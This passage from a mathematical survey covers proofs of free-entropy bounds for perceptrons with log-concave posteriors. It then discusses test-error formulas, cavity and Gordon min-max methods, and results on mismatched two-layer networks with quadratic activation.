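The vector $z$ and the numbers $v_\mu$ are standard Gaussian and stay fixed like the data, while the partition function integrates over $w$ and the Gaussian numbers $\xi_\mu$. At $t=0$ the model is the original perceptron, and at $t=1$ the samples and weights decouple. The $v_\mu$ term represents the part of the score $s_\mu$ that all replicas share, and the $\xi_\mu$ term represents the part that varies between them.

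The labels do not depend on $t$, so the derivative involves only $H_t$ and not the law of the data. After Gaussian integration by parts, the sum rule has the remainder

$$\frac12\int_0^1\mathbb E\Big\langle(\rho-R_{11})(\beta^2r-\beta\delta-S_{11})-(q-R_{12})(\beta^2r-S_{12})+2\beta\lambda(m-M)(h-H_1)\Big\rangle_t\,dt .$$

Here $R_{11}=\|w\|^2/d$, $R_{12}=w\cdot w'/d$ and $M=\theta\cdot w/d$. The other three quantities are sums over samples:

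$$S_{11}=\frac1d\sum_\mu\big[\beta u''(s_\mu)+\beta^2u'(s_\mu)^2\big],\quad S_{12}=\frac{\beta^2}d\sum_\mu u'(s_\mu)u'(s'_\mu),\quad H_1=\frac1d\sum_\mu y_\mu u'(s_\mu).$$

As in the one-layer proof, these products have no definite sign, so the path must set the mean of one factor in each to zero to make them vanish. This works because $R_{11}$, $R_{12}$ and $M$ concentrate and the sums over samples have bounded second moments.

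### Two bounds that differ in the order of optimisation

The potential combines a scalar problem for one sample with one for a single weight:

$$F=\frac{\beta\delta\rho}2-\frac{\beta^2r(\rho-q)}2-\lambda\beta mh+\alpha\Psi(\rho,q,m)+\Lambda(r,\delta,h),$$

$$\Psi=\mathbb E\ln\mathbb E_\xi\,e^{\beta u_y(\lambda ym+\sqrt q\,v+\sqrt{\rho-q}\,\xi)},\qquad \Lambda=\mathbb E\ln\int dw\;e^{\beta[(\sqrt r\,z+\lambda h\theta)w-\phi(w)-\frac{\kappa+\delta}2w^2]} .$$

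In $\Lambda$, the letters $w$, $z$ and $\theta$ stand for single entries. Let $F^\star(\rho,r)=\sup_{q,m}\inf_{\delta,h}F$, with the variables restricted to bounded ranges that contain every stationary point. Camilli and colleagues prove that

$$\sup_{\rho\ge0}\,\inf_{r\ge0}F^\star(\rho,r)\;\le\;\liminf_{d\to\infty}f_d\;\le\;\limsup_{d\to\infty}f_d\;\le\;\inf_{r\ge0}\,\sup_{\rho\ge0}F^\star(\rho,r).$$

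For the upper bound, they hold $r$ constant and let $\rho$, $q$ and $m$ follow the posterior means of $R_{11}$, $R_{12}$ and $M$. At each $t$ they choose $\delta$ and $h$ to minimise the potential. Both variables enter the exponent linearly, so $\Lambda$ is convex in $(\delta,h)$, and Jensen's inequality gives the bound.

The lower bound reverses these roles. Now $\rho$ is constant, while $r$, $\delta$ and $h$ follow the means of the sums over samples, and $q$ and $m$ maximise the potential. This requires $\Psi$ to be concave in $(q,m)$, which follows from the Prékopa–Leindler inequality.

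The lower bound also requires $\delta\ge0$, since a negative penalty could destroy log-concavity. The path sets $\beta\delta$ equal to the mean of $S_{12}-S_{11}$, and we can find its sign by shifting each score $s_\mu$ by a number $x_\mu$. The log partition function is concave in these shifts by the Prékopa–Leindler inequality. The sum of its second derivatives at zero, divided by $d$, is the posterior mean of $S_{11}-S_{12}$. This mean therefore cannot be positive, so $\delta\ge0$. Camilli and colleagues describe this inequality as the log-concave substitute for a positive remainder.

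### Do the bounds match?

The bounds match if and only if swapping the supremum over $\rho$ and the infimum over $r$ leaves the value unchanged. It is enough for $F^\star$ to have a saddle point that is a maximum in $\rho$ and a minimum in $r$. Sion's minimax theorem already justifies the swap for the other four variables, because $F$ is concave in $(q,m)$ and convex in $(\delta,h)$.

Camilli and colleagues have no general proof that the last exchange is valid. They computed $F^\star$ on grids of 50 by 50 points for the logistic loss with $\lambda=1$, and every surface had a saddle. The tests included $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=3$, high and low temperatures ($\beta=1$ and $100$), strong and weak quadratic penalties ($\kappa=1$ and $0.01$), and a smooth version of the absolute-value penalty.

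They chose the two values of $\alpha$ to lie on either side of 2, which they give as the point beyond which no perceptron fits all the labels. But 2 is the threshold for $\lambda=0$. For clouds with separated centres, it solves

$$\frac1\alpha=\min_c\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,Z-c(\lambda+G))^2\big]$$

with independent standard Gaussian $Z$ and $G$, which gives $\alpha\approx3.7$ at $\lambda=1$. Both tested values therefore lie in the regime where a perfect fit exists, and the numerical evidence does not extend beyond it.

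### Training and test error

If the bounds match for the given loss and for all small changes to it, derivatives of the free entropy give the errors. Multiplying the loss by a factor close to 1 and differentiating in that factor gives the mean training loss,

$$-\,\mathbb E\,\frac{\mathbb E_\xi\big[u_y(\nu)\,e^{\beta u_y(\nu)}\big]}{\mathbb E_\xi\big[e^{\beta u_y(\nu)}\big]},\qquad \nu=\lambda ym+\sqrt q\,v+\sqrt{\rho-q}\,\xi ,$$

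with all parameters at their optimal values. For the test error, Camilli and colleagues add fresh samples whose weight in the Hamiltonian tends to zero. The score on a new input has the law of $\nu$ without the factor $e^{\beta u_y(\nu)}$. That factor describes how the posterior has adapted to a label it has seen.

A new score is thus Gaussian with mean $\lambda ym$ and variance $\rho$. The probability that it has the wrong sign is $N(-\lambda m/\sqrt\rho)$, where $N$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. Since $m^2\le\rho$, this probability is at least $N(-\lambda)$, the error of a classifier that knows $\theta$. This lower bound is about 16% at $\lambda=1$.

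The zero-temperature limit needs care because $\rho-q$ vanishes as $\beta\to\infty$. The Brascamp–Lieb inequality keeps $\beta(\rho-q)$ below $1/\kappa$, so this product can replace $q$ as a variable. The resulting bounds on the minimum of the penalised loss again differ only in the order of the optimisations over $\rho$ and $r$.

### Gaussian min-max and cavity proofs

The zero-temperature test error agrees with an earlier formula that others derived from Gordon's min-max theorem. This theorem compares an optimisation problem containing a full Gaussian matrix with a simpler one containing only Gaussian vectors. It is well suited to minimisers of convex losses, but a posterior at positive temperature is not such a minimiser.

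Cavity proofs work at positive temperature but, like the min-max proofs, they usually assume that the full system of equations has a unique solution. The 2026 bounds do not need this assumption and hold even if they do not match, but getting an exact limit from them depends on exchanging $\rho$ and $r$. The cavity theorem for regression has an advantage for squared loss because its condition has been checked in that case.

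In some problems the cavity method gives an exact limit without log-concavity. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, study the set of linear classifiers of fixed length that label every training point correctly, possibly with a margin. For data from two Gaussian clouds or a logistic model, and for small enough $\alpha$, they prove a formula for the logarithm of the set's volume. The formula takes a supremum over the overlap with the teacher and an infimum over the overlap between the parts of two classifiers orthogonal to the teacher.

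All but an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers that fit the training data perfectly have nearly the same test error. In numerical comparisons, gradient descent and a linear program find classifiers with lower test error than this.

### Mismatched two-layer networks

Log-concavity generally fails once there are several hidden units to tell apart. If the second-layer weights are equal and the prior treats the units alike, swapping two units leaves the posterior density unchanged. Log-concavity would then require the density to be at least as high at the average of the original and swapped weight matrices, where the two units are identical. A posterior concentrated on specialised units violates this condition. Camilli and colleagues suggest networks with weight matrices of fixed rank as a possible next case, based on preliminary replica calculations.

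The replica formula of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues also covers mismatch when the student has the same width as its teacher, but it is unproved and assumes replica symmetry. It has separate $p\times p$ matrices for the overlap with the teacher, the overlap between replicas and the posterior variance. Committee symmetry reduces each matrix to two numbers. The formula predicts which weight decay brings the test error closest to the Bayes-optimal error.

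*The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem for a student wider than its teacher when the activation is quadratic. The teacher has a number of hidden units proportional to $d$, the student has $p\ge d$ units, and $n$ is of order $d^2$. The student minimises the squared loss plus $\lambda\|W\|^2$, where $\lambda$ is now the weight decay.

The output is again linear in a matrix, now $S=W^{\mathsf T}W/\sqrt{pd}$, and the penalty equals $\lambda\sqrt{pd}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,S$. When $p\ge d$, the student can produce every positive semidefinite $S$, so the problem becomes convex in $S$. The trace penalty favours low-rank matrices, which correspond to narrow networks.

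In the limit, the student's width $p$ matters only through the product $\lambda\sqrt{p/d}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. A student with $4d$ hidden units therefore has the same test error as one with $d$ units and twice the weight decay. The eigenvalues of the trained $S$ are distributed like those of the teacher's matrix plus Gaussian noise, after subtracting a constant and setting negative values to zero. Two equations determine the noise level and the constant.

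Erba and colleagues prove this by replacing the quadratic features with Gaussian matrices and analysing a message-passing algorithm whose fixed point is the minimiser. For $p\ge d$, every local minimum of the original loss is global, so the theorem also applies to gradient descent whenever it converges to a minimum. Simulations with $d=300$ agree closely with the predicted test error. The result covers only the minimiser and does not give the free entropy of a mismatched posterior at positive temperature.
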